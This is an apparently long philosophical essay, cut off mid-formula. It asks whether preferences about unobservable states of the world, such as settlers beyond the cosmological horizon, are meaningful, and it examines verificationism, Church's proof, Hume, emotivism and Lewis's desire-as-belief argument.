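# Must a Preference Be Testable? Values About States of the World That No One Can Observe

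## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

People often want things they will never be able to check. A donor wants strangers abroad to recover from an illness, and many people want their friends' affection to be real, not a good imitation. Philosophers and decision theorists disagree about the standing of such preferences when no observation could ever show whether they were satisfied. Some hold that a preference with no link to possible experience is empty. Others see nothing wrong with such a preference, or think it is a mistake to ask for a test.

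The usual example is a spaceship. In *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, Yudkowsky (2008), who writes on rationality and artificial intelligence, imagines a ship that leaves at nearly the speed of light for a distant supercluster, a vast group of galaxies. By the time the crew sets up a colony, the expansion of the universe has accelerated so much that no message from them can ever get back. Suppose the settlers will be happy, but nobody at home will learn of it. Yudkowsky asks whether the launch is worth a "purely altruistic effort" for the settlers' sake, or whether one should think that the ship stops existing on the way.

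Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, works out where such places begin. Light that leaves our galaxy today can reach other galaxies up to about 16.6 billion light-years away, as measured at the present time. A ship that flies at a fraction v of the speed of light to a galaxy at distance R uses up R/v of that distance, and a signal home uses up another R. The colony can therefore report back only if R/v + R is no more than 16.6 billion light-years. For a ship close to light speed, the limit is about 8.3 billion light-years, and seven-eighths of the volume that such ships could eventually settle lies beyond it. Yudkowsky's supercluster must therefore be a remote one, because people at home could still exchange about seventy messages with Perseus–Pisces, the nearest major supercluster outside our own. All this assumes that today's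 standard cosmology remains roughly right.

There are many facts that we can never observe. For example, astronomers see many galaxies by light that left them billions of years ago, and Davis (2025) explains in *The Expanding Universe* that astronomers will never see those galaxies as they are today.

The distance removes every motive for caring about the settlement except concern for the settlers. Olson considers an agent who cares only about its home planet and wants the rest of the universe for its resources. To that agent, a settlement beyond the limit is worth nothing, since neither goods nor news can come back. Olson likens the settlers to great-great-grandchildren, whom people care about with no hope of meeting them. An unobservable event can also happen nearby. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagines putting a person in a black box that tortures its prisoner for fifty years and then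 destroys all the evidence. He finds that he minds this very much, although he could never observe it.

### States, observations and preferences

A *state of the world* is a way things are, whether or not anyone observes it. An *observation* is what reaches an agent through its senses or sensors. In an example from Yudkowsky's *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)* (2007), the floor under your feet is a state, and the light it reflects into your eyes is an observation. You infer the floor from the light, though the inference is very short. The essay recommends judging beliefs by their *predictive power*, the degree to which they narrow down what someone will observe. For example, if you know the height of a building and the strength of gravity, you can predict on which tick of a clock you will hear a bowling ball dropped from it land. The alchemists could use phlogiston, their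 supposed cause of fire, to explain any fire afterwards but not to predict one.

A belief is supposed to match the world, whereas a preference is satisfied when the world matches it. If the sky is clear, someone who believes it is raining is mistaken, but someone who wants rain merely lacks what she wants. Philosophers call this difference *direction of fit*.

The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* defines a *preference* as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". In everyday talk X and Y are often goods, such as a load of wood and a crate of bricks, but an older edition of the same entry points out that which of these a person wants depends on whether she means to heat a room or build a shelter. She is ranking the results, and it is usually simpler to write these as states of the world. A *preference over states* ranks ways the world could be. An *experience-only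 preference* ranks only what the agent will experience. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth 2020) gives the example of wanting someone who went missing ten years ago to live out a happy life, even if one never finds out whether it happened. With an experience-only preference, a forged letter from the missing person would be as good as a real one if the forgery were never discovered.

A *stated preference* is what a person says he wants, and a *revealed preference* is what an observer infers from his choices. A man who says he likes trains better than planes but flies whenever both are available has stated one preference and revealed another. Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, notes that the question "Which do you prefer?" can mean "Which would you pick?", "Which do you enjoy more?" or "Which do you judge to be better?" These questions are nearly equivalent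 for tea and coffee, but they may differ for the colony, because a person can think its existence better than its absence without having occasion to enjoy it or choose it.

A *utility function* puts numbers on a ranking. In the standard model, as described in the encyclopedia article *Decision Theory*, a function u assigns a real number u(c) to each consequence c. The rational act is the one with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of its possible consequences, each multiplied by its probability given the act. Suppose a walker assigns 10 to a dry walk with free hands, 8 to a walk with an umbrella in any weather, and 0 to a soaking. If the probability of rain is p, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 10(1 − p) and carrying it has an expected utility of 8, so she should carry it when p is above 0.2. The calculation doesn't depend on her noticing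 whether she gets wet, so c can be "the colony flourishes" as easily as "I stay dry".

### Untested and untestable

An untested claim may still be testable, and Ayer (1952), in *Language, Truth, and Logic*, separates three cases. Many claims, such as one about how many chairs are in the next room, are *not yet tested*, but anyone who took the trouble could settle them. Other claims are *untestable in practice*. Ayer's example is the claim that there are mountains on the far side of the moon. No rocket could yet take him there to look, but he knew which observations would settle the question. Spacecraft have since photographed the far side. A claim is *untestable in principle* if nobody can conceive of an observation relevant to it. Ayer's example is from the metaphysician F. H. Bradley, who wrote that "the Absolute enters into, but is itself incapable of, evolution and progress".

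The colony fits this scheme badly. We know what observation would settle whether the settlers are happy, because the settlers make it every day, but no amount of engineering will let anyone at home make it. "In principle" has two senses, one logical and one physical. Moritz Schlick, who founded the Vienna Circle of logical positivists, argued in 1936 that meaning depends on logical possibility and not on what anyone could physically carry out, according to *Logical Positivism*, an introduction to readings from that school. The colony is testable in Schlick's sense, because the idea of someone going to look involves no contradiction, but it is physically untestable in principle for everyone who stays behind, because the laws of nature rule out the observation. The dispute over unobservable preferences is mostly about the physical sense, and much of the confusion comes from switching between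 the two senses.

Untestable claims can still have evidence behind them. Yudkowsky's reason for believing that the ship survives is that well-tested physical laws imply it. Those laws make no exception for objects beyond a horizon, and supposing that the ship vanishes would mean adding one. He calls this belief in the *implied invisible*, as opposed to the *additional invisible*, an unseen thing that someone asserts without support from any tested law. *The Fabric of Real Things* (2012) gives an example of the second kind, the claim that the particles at the centre of the sun briefly formed a chocolate cake on a certain day in 2003. Yudkowsky considers this claim meaningful and false, though no one could ever check it. Physical law implies that the ship still exists but not that the settlers are happy, so for that part of the belief people at home have to rely on what they know about crews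 and colonies.

### What "non-empirical value" can mean

A *non-empirical value* is one that no observation could confirm. The phrase covers at least three quite different things.

In the colony example, someone has a preference about a fact they cannot observe. The fact is an ordinary one about how some people are faring, but no news of it can leave the colony.

"Suffering is bad" is a value judgement that no observation seems able to test, even when the suffering is in plain view. Harman (1977), in *Ethics and Observation*, compares two people. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the tracks of particles visible, and thinks, "There goes a proton." It is reasonable to explain his thought by supposing that there was a proton. A passer-by sees some children set a cat on fire and immediately thinks that it is wrong. To explain her thought, we need the children,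 the cat, the fire and her moral upbringing. The actual wrongness of the act seems to add nothing to the explanation, so her thought is no evidence for it. Harman distinguishes this from the case of black holes. No signal comes out of a black hole, but hypotheses about its interior still connect with observation indirectly, through the rest of physics. The same is true of hypotheses about the colony; Olson remarks that settling the region beyond the limit is, seen from home, much like settling the inside of a black hole. McGrath (2021), in *Moral Confirmation vs. Moral Explanation*, challenges Harman's view of moral judgement. She argues that evidence can confirm a claim that does not explain it, and that moral principles may then be open to the same kind of testing as scientific ones.

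A person can have a preference about something that may not exist. Wentworth's example is the happiness of ghosts. Someone who cares about ghosts wants them to actually be happy, and would not be satisfied with only believing they are. If there are no ghosts, it is hard to say what would count as giving this person what he wants.

One wish can involve more than one of these difficulties. Suppose a person wants the colony to flourish because happiness is good. No one can observe whether the colony flourishes, and the judgement that happiness is good can't be tested. An answer to one difficulty may not help with the other.

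### Four questions

Much of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions about the same preference.

Does the preference have *meaning*? That is, do the words "the colony flourishes" describe a way the world could be, so that there is something to want?

In decision theory, whether a preference is *coherent* depends on how it fits with the person's other attitudes, whatever they are about. Someone who prefers a large colony to a small one, a small one to none, and no colony to a large one has incoherent preferences because they run in a circle, even though each preference is meaningful on its own.

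One question is whether there is *reason to act on* such a preference. A person might rank worlds with complete consistency by the number of pebbles in some distant galaxy, but it does not follow that she ought to spend her savings on pebbles. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s entry on decision theory calls the theory a minimal account of rationality because it leaves aside which values are appropriate.

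Can *anyone else find out* that she holds it? Paying for the launch would be some evidence that she cares about the settlers, though she might also pay because she wants fame. But as Wentworth observes, her choices cannot show how much she values the happiness of people she cannot affect at all, though she may still value it.

These questions are easy to confuse because "incoherent" is used in two senses. *This Territory Does Not Exist* (2020), a reply to Yudkowsky, describes the claim that something "really exists" as "incoherent", which, judging from the context, means "without meaning". A decision theorist who calls a preference incoherent means that it conflicts with the person's other preferences, and the person could resolve the conflict by changing one of those instead.

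Four positions give different answers:

- Only preferences about experience make sense, because a claim about the world has meaning only if some possible experience bears on it (the view known as *verificationism*).
- Preferences are not open to test at all, because they express what someone is for or against and do not describe anything.
- Values are claims that can be true or false, and people come to know them through experience or in some other way.
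- A preference need only be coherent with the agent's other preferences, and it may be about any state of the world, observable or not.

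## The view that only preferences about experience make sense

Verificationism is a theory about what sentences mean, and turning it into a theory about what people can want takes a further step. The Vienna Circle developed the theory of meaning. Friedrich Waismann first stated its principle explicitly in 1930, according to the encyclopedia article *Verifiability Principle*. Ayer attended the Circle's meetings in early 1933, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Jules Ayer*, and brought the idea to English readers in 1936 in *Language, Truth, and Logic*. He tried to repair the principle in a new introduction to the second edition in 1946.

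### Ayer's principle and Church's proof

In 1936 Ayer held that a sentence states a fact, for a given person, only if that person knows which observations would lead him to accept or reject it. A sentence that fits with anything he might experience gives him no information about the world. (Ayer dealt separately with tautologies, which are true by the meanings of their words.) Ayer asked only that some possible experience count for or against the sentence. He did not require proof, because he did not want to throw out the laws of science along with metaphysics. No finite series of observations can prove that arsenic is poisonous, for example, since the claim covers every dose anyone will ever take.

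Since "count for or against" is vague, Ayer also gave a logical version. A statement is meaningful if adding it to certain other premises lets us deduce an observation that we could not deduce from those premises alone. By 1946 he had seen that every statement passes this test because it puts no limit on what the other premises can be. For example, from "the Absolute is lazy" and the added premise "if the Absolute is lazy, this is white", we can deduce "this is white", which we can't deduce from the added premise alone. *Ayer on the criterion of verifiability* (2004), a set of lecture notes, credits the objection to the philosopher Isaiah Berlin.

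His revised version limits them:

- A statement is *directly verifiable* if it is itself an observation statement, or if, together with other observation statements, it implies a further one that they do not imply alone.
- A statement is *indirectly verifiable* if, together with certain other premises, it implies a directly verifiable statement that they do not imply alone. Each of these premises must be analytic (true by definition), directly verifiable, or a statement that we can independently show to be indirectly verifiable.

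A statement then has literal meaning if it is analytic or verifiable in one of these two ways. Ayer allowed analytic premises so that scientists could still talk about things no one can observe. These premises can supply what he calls a dictionary, which translates statements about such things into statements that someone can check.

The repair lasted three years. Church (1949), in *Alfred Jules Ayer, Language, Truth and Logic*, a short review of the second edition, showed that almost any sentence still gets through. His proof needs three observation statements, none of which implies another. Let O₁ be "the clock is ticking", O₂ "the paper is white" and O₃ "the apple is red", and let S be any statement at all. Church combines them into one compound statement:

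C = (¬O₁ ∧ O₂) ∨ (O₃ ∧ ¬S)

In words, either the clock is not ticking and the paper is white, or the apple is red and S is false.

1. Add O₁ to C. If the clock is ticking, the first half of C is false, so the second half must be true, and the apple is red. The ticking clock alone does not imply a red apple. C is therefore directly verifiable, and Ayer's rules allow it as a premise.
2. Add S to C. If S is true, the second half of C is false, so the first half must be true, and the paper is white.
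3. Suppose that C alone does not imply that the paper is white. Then S, with the help of a permitted premise, implies an observation that the premise does not imply alone. S is indirectly verifiable and so has meaning.
4. Suppose instead that C alone does imply that the paper is white. Then each half of C must imply it, including the second. So "the apple is red" and "S is false" together imply that the paper is white, although the red apple alone does not. That makes "S is false" directly verifiable.

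So for any statement S, either S or its denial passes. Ayer could hardly call S nonsense while granting that its denial has meaning, so he would have to accept S as meaningful too.

The philosopher Carl Hempel reached the same result with a shorter argument, which *Ayer on the criterion of verifiability* also sets out. He assumes that a sentence has meaning exactly when it is true or false. If someone points at something red and says, "This is red and the Absolute is lazy," the sentence implies an observation, so it has meaning and must be true or false. If it is true, the Absolute is lazy, and if it is false, the Absolute is not lazy, since the thing is red. In both cases "the Absolute is lazy" is true or false, and therefore meaningful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ayer went on believing that meaning and evidence are closely connected, but thought that a foolproof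 criterion would have to wait for a satisfactory account of how evidence confirms a statement.

Ayer's principle rules out hardly anything, so nobody can use it to rule out caring about the colony. This doesn't show that such caring makes sense.

The colony would probably have passed even if the principle had worked, because Ayer, like Schlick, required only that an observation be conceivable. Ayer argued that it is a contingent fact when a person lives, just as it is a contingent fact where he is. So if distant events are observable in principle, past events are too, even though no one can now go and watch them.

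The question of whether the settlers are *happy* is harder for Ayer. He was inclined, with some unease, to read statements about other people's experiences as statements about their behaviour. On that reading, a perfect imitation of a friend's affection would be affection, so someone who received it and wanted the real thing would already have it.

### From meaning to preference

The conclusion that only preferences about experience make sense requires a stricter principle, one that ties meaning to what a person expects to experience. *This Territory Does Not Exist*, a 2020 post on the rationality and artificial intelligence forum LessWrong, defends such a principle. It begins with someone describing an imaginary world. He explains its physics, tells a few stories about what happens there, and adds that nothing can ever pass between that world and ours. Then he says that it "really exists".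 The blogger had asked several people to define those two words without mentioning expectations, and nobody had managed it.

The blogger then says the same of our own world. All our predictions about bricks and chairs come from our model of the world, which the blogger calls the map. The claim that the map describes something real yields no further prediction, so the blogger regards it as meaningless. The blogger exempts mathematics, and considers the everyday use of "exists" harmless as shorthand for "my experiences will fit a map that has this in it". On this view "the ship has vanished" is as empty as "the ship is still there", so the blogger does not think that the spaceship vanishes on the way.

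Applied to preferences, the reasoning goes like this:

1. A claim about what exists has meaning only if it constrains what a person expects to experience.
2. Whether the colony exists makes no difference to what anyone at home will experience.
3. So "the colony exists" has no meaning for anyone at home.
4. To prefer one thing to another, a person needs two things that differ, and here she has no difference to care about.

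In the comments under *This Territory Does Not Exist*, the blogger accepts the conclusion without laying out the steps in this form. The blogger writes that altruism is an incoherent preference "because it refers to entities that are meaningless", and that nobody could build a mind that pursued an incoherent goal. The blogger distinguishes this from wanting the impossible. Wanting a unicorn makes sense even though no one can get one, but wanting one plus one to equal "blrgh" makes no sense, because "blrgh" doesn't name anything. When a commenter objects that climbing Mount Everest requires a real Mount Everest, the blogger answers that having the experience of climbing it does not.

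On this view, a person can still want some of her own future experiences to be more likely and others less, and can act on her beliefs about how to bring that about. She could pay for the launch because she would enjoy watching the ship leave, for example, but not for the settlers' sake.

The position is more consistent than it may look, because the blogger applies it to neighbours as well as to the colony. Nobody can observe whether the man next door has an inner life, so helping him raises the same problem as helping the settlers. The blogger suspects that "it all adds up to normality", and that whatever justifies kindness to neighbours will also justify the launch. A commenter who agreed with nearly everything else in the post was uneasy about these two cases. He saw nothing difficult about altruism. If other people have experiences, he would prefer them to be pleasant.

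The claim about minds adds little to the case. The blogger grants that if altruism "was accepted to be coherent, then it would be possible" to build an altruistic mind, so the claim depends on the theory of meaning and does not support it. Asked what would follow if verificationism were wrong, the blogger was unsure, but suggested that the impossibility of getting any evidence for an external world "might be enough to doom altruism". We can also easily describe a mind that uses its map to work out which launch would lead to the most happy settlers and then chooses that launch. The blogger could deny only that this counts as pursuing the settlers' happiness.

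Several commenters argued in the opposite direction. They said that since people do value things that are real, a theory with no room for such values must be too narrow. The blogger replied that wanting what a phrase seems to describe doesn't prove that the phrase has meaning. This is a fair point, and *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)* gives an example that supports it. A professor teaches that the novelist Wulky Wilkinsen is a "retropositional author", which students can tell from his "alienated resublimation". All the professor can say about either term is that it goes with the other. A student might sincerely hope that Wilkinsen is retropositional, even though the word has no meaning.

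### The cake in the sun

The colony differs from Wilkinsen's retropositionality because we already know what people are and what it means for them to be happy. Yudkowsky bases his reply on this difference. In *No Logical Positivist I* (2008), which *This Territory Does Not Exist* quotes at length, he argues that an untestable statement can get its meaning from its parts. He counts the claim about a momentary chocolate cake in the sun as meaningful because experience has taught us what suns and cakes are, and we know how to place things in space and time.

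He then points out that the ordinary alternative is also untestable, since no observation could tell us that the centre held hydrogen and helium at that moment and not cake. But the claim about hydrogen and helium follows from general beliefs that we have tested many times, so it is meaningful and probably true, even though we can't test it against the cake. We have the same kind of support for believing that the distant ship exists. Ayer would presumably have agreed that the claim about the cake is meaningful, since it is a contingent fact that nobody was there to see it.

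The blogger answers that the hydrogen is part of the map. Another map could leave out the centre of the sun at that moment and make all the same predictions, and the blogger thinks that asking which map is real confuses a map with the territory. Yudkowsky holds that believing in the photon (a particle of light) after it passes out of reach requires only the belief that certain simple equations describe the universe. The blogger thinks even that belief is unnecessary, because "these equations describe my expectations" is simpler and serves the same purpose. The blogger's model is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that averages over all the computer programs that fit the data, giving more weight to shorter ones, and never marks any of them as real.

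The blogger is right that a simple map may still be wrong about what no one can see, but this bears on whether the hydrogen claim is true, and the dispute is over whether it means anything. Anyone who says that two maps make the same predictions but differ about the centre of the sun must understand what they differ about. The blogger can treat this as a difference between two pieces of mathematics, and mathematics is exempt. Even so, a person who understands both maps can say which one she would like to be accurate, unless "accurate" can only mean "good at predicting", which is the point in dispute.

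Yudkowsky's *The Useful Idea of Truth* gives a rival account of meaning, in which a meaningful belief has a truth-condition, some way reality can be that would make the belief true or false. His example is a psychological test in which a girl, Sally, puts her marble in a basket and someone moves the marble while she is away. Children over about four say that she will look in the basket. They track where the marble is separately from where Sally believes it is. Her belief that the marble is in the basket is false because the marble is somewhere else, whether or not she ever looks.

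The blogger objects that such accounts are circular. One commenter defines reality as the place our sense data come from, which assumes that they come from somewhere. Another commenter under *This Territory Does Not Exist* accepts the circularity and says that "exists" is a primitive, a word so basic that people can only talk around it. The blogger thinks this is a strange primitive, since it is useless for prediction and nobody can get evidence about it. But a third commenter observes that "experience", "expect" and "map", which the blogger relies on throughout, are hard to define too. Every account has to leave some words undefined, so the lack of a definition for "exists" is a weaker objection than the blogger supposes.

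### One's own past and future

A commenter under *This Territory Does Not Exist* argues that if other people are meaningless posits, then so are one's own past and future selves, and all goals are doomed, including selfish ones. The blogger replies that claims about future experiences are meaningful, so a person can have and act on preferences about those experiences, and that this doesn't require the past to exist.

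The blogger accepts that, on this view, some statements about the past become meaningless. Suppose someone rolls a die, sees a six, and then erases the information from her brain. According to the blogger, "It was a six" is now meaningless because it no longer bears on anything she will experience. The same would apply to a woman who hopes that she was kind to her father in a conversation that nobody now remembers. Her hope would have no content unless a letter or recording could still turn up.

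The blogger's account of anticipated experience weakens the reply about the future. On this account, an anticipated experience is an estimate of the percentage of "future-mes" who will have that experience, and whether any of those future selves actually exist is again a meaningless question, because "it's all just models". So when the blogger prefers less pain tomorrow, the preference is about figures in a model. The settlers are figures in the same model, so if a preference about one's own modelled future makes sense, it is hard to see why a preference about theirs should not. A commenter also noticed that the blogger had explained expectations in terms of models, when expectations were supposed to give models their meaning. This weakens the experience-only view more than any other objection in the thread, because it applies to the one kind of preference that the blogger wanted to keep.

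### The argument from the multiverse

A month later the blogger tried a different argument in *The Short Case for Verificationism*. It uses the "level IV multiverse", the hypothesis of the physicist Max Tegmark that every consistent mathematical structure exists as a world. There are three premises:

1. The level IV multiverse is possible.
2. If it is possible, we cannot know that we are not in it.
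3. If we are in it, claims about what exists in our world are meaningless, because we exist at the same time in worlds where they are true and in worlds where they are not.

The blogger concludes that we cannot know that claims about what exists in our world are meaningful. This conclusion is weaker than verificationism. One commenter called it an argument that nobody can know verificationism is false, and was not troubled by it.

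The third premise depends on who "we" refers to. Suppose the multiverse contains many exact copies of a donor, some in worlds with a flourishing colony and some in worlds without one. The premise holds only if all these copies are a single person who lives in all the worlds at once. If each copy is a separate person in her own world, then "the colony flourishes" is true when some of them say it and false when others do, and each of them just doesn't know which copy she is. Similarly, if two travellers wake up in identical hotel rooms, one in Leeds and one in York, "I am in Leeds" is meaningful when either of them says it, even though neither can tell which city they are in.

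In the thread under *The Short Case for Verificationism*, this became a dispute about whether the future branches or diverges. If it branches, there is no fact yet about what will happen to me. If it diverges, there is such a fact, but observers just like me elsewhere will see something else. The commenter who drew the distinction said that people usually think of the many worlds of quantum mechanics as branching and of distant regions of space as diverging. He leaned towards branching for level IV, which favours the blogger. The blogger went further and called the distinction meaningless, since any universe that we can't tell apart from ours contains a copy of us. This assumes that a difference nobody can detect is no difference. That assumption is very close to verificationism, so a reader who isn't already a verificationist has little reason to accept it.

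Another commenter gave a simpler argument for the same ignorance. If we cannot prove that we are not living in a simulation, we cannot settle what exists, however good our predictions are. It does not follow that the question is meaningless. He also asked why an improbable multiverse should matter so much, and the blogger answered that the argument requires only that one be possible. A bare possibility may be enough to rule out certainty, but it is not enough to decide what to do. A donor who sees a one-in-ten chance that her talk of the colony is meaningless can weigh the nine-in-ten chance that it is meaningful against the cost of the launch, much as she would allow for the chance of engine failure. The blogger also admits to being less than fully certain of verificationism.

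### Does the principle pass its own test?

The principle that a belief must constrain expectations to be meaningful does not seem to constrain any expectations. If it applies to itself, it is meaningless. In the comments on *This Territory Does Not Exist*, the blogger gives two replies to this old objection. The first is that verificationism is an account of what "meaning" means, not a belief about the world. The second is that the principle covers only claims about what exists, and it is not such a claim. Some commenters thought this was an evasion because, in their view, the blogger had rejected claims about existence for failing to constrain expectations, and the principle also fails to constrain them.

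Ayer had given the first of these replies in 1946. He offered the principle as a definition, though not an entirely arbitrary one, and granted that anyone was free to adopt another. He claimed that we cannot understand a statement that fails the test in the way we understand scientific hypotheses and common-sense remarks. He admitted that he no longer expected metaphysicians to accept this.

The reply saves the principle from refuting itself, but people don't have to adopt a definition. An altruist can accept that "the colony flourishes" has no meaning in the blogger's sense, point out that she understands it in the ordinary sense, and still want the colony to flourish.

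The stricter principle also has a problem like the one Church found in Ayer's. A commenter remarks that "atoms exist" predicts something only in combination with other claims, such as claims about how instruments work. If we may add any claims we like, every sentence will constrain expectations, and if we may add none, almost no sentence will. The blogger's solution is to compare whole maps, as physicists do when they ask whether a proposed theory would lead to a different result in any experiment. This is sensible, but it does not test sentences individually. "The ship still exists" is part of a map that predicts extremely well, and the blogger has no test that would remove that sentence and leave the rest.

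### What remains of the view

The blogger backed away from the conclusion about preferences in the comments on *The Short Case for Verificationism*. A commenter complained that most of what people care about now fell outside "meaning". The blogger replied that the theory changes neither people's decisions nor their expectations, and asked what interesting things people need to deal with that affect neither. The blogger added that the theory suggested some utility functions were "somewhat incoherent", but did not necessarily stand by that and preferred to let utility functions "range broadly".

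This aside abandons the fourth step of the reasoning about the colony, though without arguing for the change. Two maps can make all the same predictions but contain different numbers of happy settlers, and a utility function that ranges broadly can assign them different values. A person can therefore accept the blogger's theory of meaning and still pay for the launch out of concern for the settlers.

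Two more modest points still hold. First, if a person prefers X to Y but will never experience any difference between them, she should still be able to explain how they differ. "A coherent concept should be capable of explanation", as the blogger writes under *This Territory Does Not Exist*. The donor can explain the difference, since her settlers would eat, quarrel and sing much as people do here. Wilkinsen's loyal student can't, and neither, probably, can someone who wants the entire universe to be one foot further to the left, which is the blogger's own example of an empty difference. Because this standard requires an explanation and not a test, it doesn't rule out most ordinary preferences about unobservable things.

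The other is a warning about disputes. *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)* opens with two people arguing over whether a tree that falls with no one near makes a sound. Both expect to find the tree in the same place and, if they had left a recorder beside it, to hear the same thing on playback. They disagree only about the word "sound", and could argue forever. Yudkowsky advises people in an argument to look for the difference in what they anticipate. One of the blogger's critics thinks that verificationism defeats itself but still uses it as a rule of thumb for guessing which controversies anyone will ever resolve. Ayer ended by defending his principle as a matter of method.

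The advice works less well for preferences than for beliefs. Two donors may agree about everything they expect to see, and about how the settlers will probably fare, and still disagree about whether to pay for the ship. Comparing predictions will not settle their disagreement, but it is not merely verbal, because the outcome decides whether the ship is launched.

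## The view that preferences are not open to test at all

On David Hume's view, two donors could agree on every prediction and still disagree about the launch. In Book 2 of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739; full text at Hume Texts Online), he argues that passions, which for him include desires, cannot be true or false. A belief is true if it agrees with what it copies, but a passion doesn't copy anything. Hume writes that his anger no more refers to any other object than his being thirsty, or sick, or "more than five foot high" does. He concludes that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger.

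Hume thinks a passion can be called unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief, such as the belief that something exists when it doesn't or that a means will work when it won't. Even then, he thinks the belief is unreasonable rather than the passion.

On this view, the donor doesn't have to prove anything when she prefers a flourishing colony to an empty planet. But Hume's comparison of passions to height goes too far. A person's height isn't about anything, whereas anger is usually directed at someone, and the donor's wish is that the settlers flourish. Nobody could identify her wish without saying what it is for. Later followers of Hume kept his conclusion and looked for a better argument for it.

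### Direction of fit

Elizabeth Anscombe gave an example in *Intention* (1957). A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may end up identical. If both say "butter" but the man has margarine in his basket, the detective has recorded the purchase wrongly and should correct his list. The shopper's mistake is in what he bought, and it would be absurd for him to fix it by changing "butter" to "margarine" on his own list.

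The two lists have the same content, so a desire can be as much about the world as a belief is and still not be false. Unlike the detective, the shopper can write his list without seeing what goes into the basket. If he posted it to a shop and never heard back, it would still be a list of what he wanted.

Michael Smith, in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987), replaced the metaphor of fitting with an account of what beliefs and desires tend to do. A belief that *p* tends to disappear when the person has a perception that *p* is not so. A desire that *p* tends to survive that perception and disposes the person to bring *p* about. Someone who wants milk and believes there is some in the fridge gives up the belief when she opens the door and sees none, but she still wants milk and goes out to buy some. Smith needs the word "tends" because people sometimes keep a belief against the evidence,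 and sometimes stop wanting a job that has gone to someone else.

Smith's account can separate the donor's belief that the settlers flourish from her desire that they do, even though no perception of a failing colony will ever reach her. A disposition can exist without ever being triggered, as a glass can be fragile and never break. If news of a famine did arrive, she would stop believing that the settlers were flourishing, but she would still want them to flourish and would send food if she could. Before the launch, she also shows her desire in the ordinary way, by paying, but once the ship is out of reach, the desire consists entirely in what she would do if she could act.

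### How the positivists exempted values

The philosophers who were keenest to test statements against experience did not try to test values. In *Language, Truth, and Logic*, Ayer argued that if I tell someone, "You acted wrongly in stealing that money," I state no more than if I had said, "You stole that money." On this view, called *emotivism*, the word "wrongly" works like a tone of horror. It expresses my disapproval, and there is nothing in that to verify. If I were instead reporting that I disapprove, I would be making a claim about my psychology, which someone could check.

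Rudolf Carnap, another member of the Vienna Circle, proposed in *Philosophy and Logical Syntax* (1935) that a value statement is a command in a misleading grammatical form, so that "Killing is evil" amounts to "Do not kill." In a reply to the philosopher Abraham Kaplan published in 1963, he used the idea of an *optative*, a sentence that expresses a wish in the form "would that it were so". Optatives suit unobservable states better than commands do, because a command needs someone to receive it. We can wish that settlers beyond the horizon would flourish even though we can't order them to. Carnap had strong political convictions and saw no conflict between acting on them and denying that they were factual claims.

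Charles Stevenson, an American philosopher, offered an explanation in *Ethics and Language* (1944) of how people can argue about values even if values make no claims. His rough model of "This is good" is "I approve of this; do so as well." The first half is a statement about the speaker, and the second half is an invitation, which can't be true or false. He separated *disagreement in belief*, where two people cannot both be right about the facts, from *disagreement in attitude*, where they want things that cannot both happen. In one of his examples, two friends plan to dine together, but only one wants a restaurant with music. They may agree on the facts about every restaurant in town and still disagree about where to eat.

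The donors can disagree in both ways. If one of them thinks the ship will break up on the way and the other doesn't, engineers may be able to settle the matter. If they give the ship the same chances and one of them simply doesn't care about people she will never meet, the engineers can't help. Stevenson thought that many disagreements in attitude rest on disagreements in belief, so that facts often end them indirectly, but he saw no guarantee of this. (The American philosopher John Dewey thought that experience could test values themselves.)

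In Harman's case of the burning cat, the fact that the act is wrong seems to explain nothing. This would not have surprised Ayer, who held that there was no such fact. Many people find another consequence of his account hard to accept. If the children approve of what they are doing and know all the facts about the cat, the passer-by can condemn them and try to change them, but she can't truthfully say that they have overlooked anything.

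### The content still has to mean something

Carnap's optative has two parts. "Would that" expresses the attitude, which no evidence could support or refute. The rest is an ordinary sentence, "the settlers flourish", which must still mean something even if emotivism is true. "Would that Wilkinsen were retropositional" is also an optative, but it expresses no wish that anyone could grant, because "retropositional" has no meaning.

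Emotivism therefore answers only part of the verificationist challenge. The donor doesn't need an observation that would show flourishing to be good, because she makes no such claim by wanting it. But she still has to be able to say what she wants, and she needs evidence for her beliefs about how to get it, such as that her money will pay for a ship and that the crew has a decent chance of surviving the journey.

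By Ayer's own standard "the settlers flourish" has meaning, and he would have had no objection to her holding an untested attitude towards it.

*This Territory Does Not Exist* would object, because on its stricter theory "the settlers flourish" is meaningless for everyone at home, and putting "would that" in front doesn't give it meaning. But this objection is to the sentence itself, so it applies to belief as much as to desire. A belief and a desire can share a content, just as Anscombe's two lists could both say "butter". So anyone who grants that the donor can *believe* that the settlers flourish has granted that there is something for her to want. Yudkowsky's reasons for thinking that we can have beliefs about the distant ship are therefore also reasons for thinking that we can have preferences about it.

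### Lewis's argument that desire is not belief

Everything so far assumes that wanting is separate from believing, which many philosophers have doubted. They hold that people act intentionally only for something they see as desirable, a view Velleman discusses in *The Guise of the Good*. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* reports a related view, that judging something good can lead a person to act without any prior desire. If wanting something were simply believing it good, a preference could be mistaken, and evidence might count for or against it.

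David Lewis attacked this idea in a 1988 paper and its 1996 sequel. *Desire as belief* (Lewis 1999), a reprint of the 1988 paper, begins with a department that must hire one of two philosophers. Neiss is your friend and a pleasant colleague. Meane is neither, but he is slightly better at philosophy, so you reluctantly vote for him. Lewis's opponent says that a belief about what is good has moved you against all your desires. Lewis replies that some desires are warm, like your desire to have Neiss around, and others are cold, like your unenthusiastic desire to hire the best candidate.

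That reply shows only that we can describe the vote in Hume's way. To refute his opponent, Lewis turned the rival view into an equation. Let C(A) be the degree to which a rational person believes A, from 0 to 1, and let V(A) be the degree to which she wants A, on a scale with the same limits. Let A° (pronounced "A halo") be the statement that A would be good. The *desire-as-belief thesis* is then:

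V(A) = C(A°)

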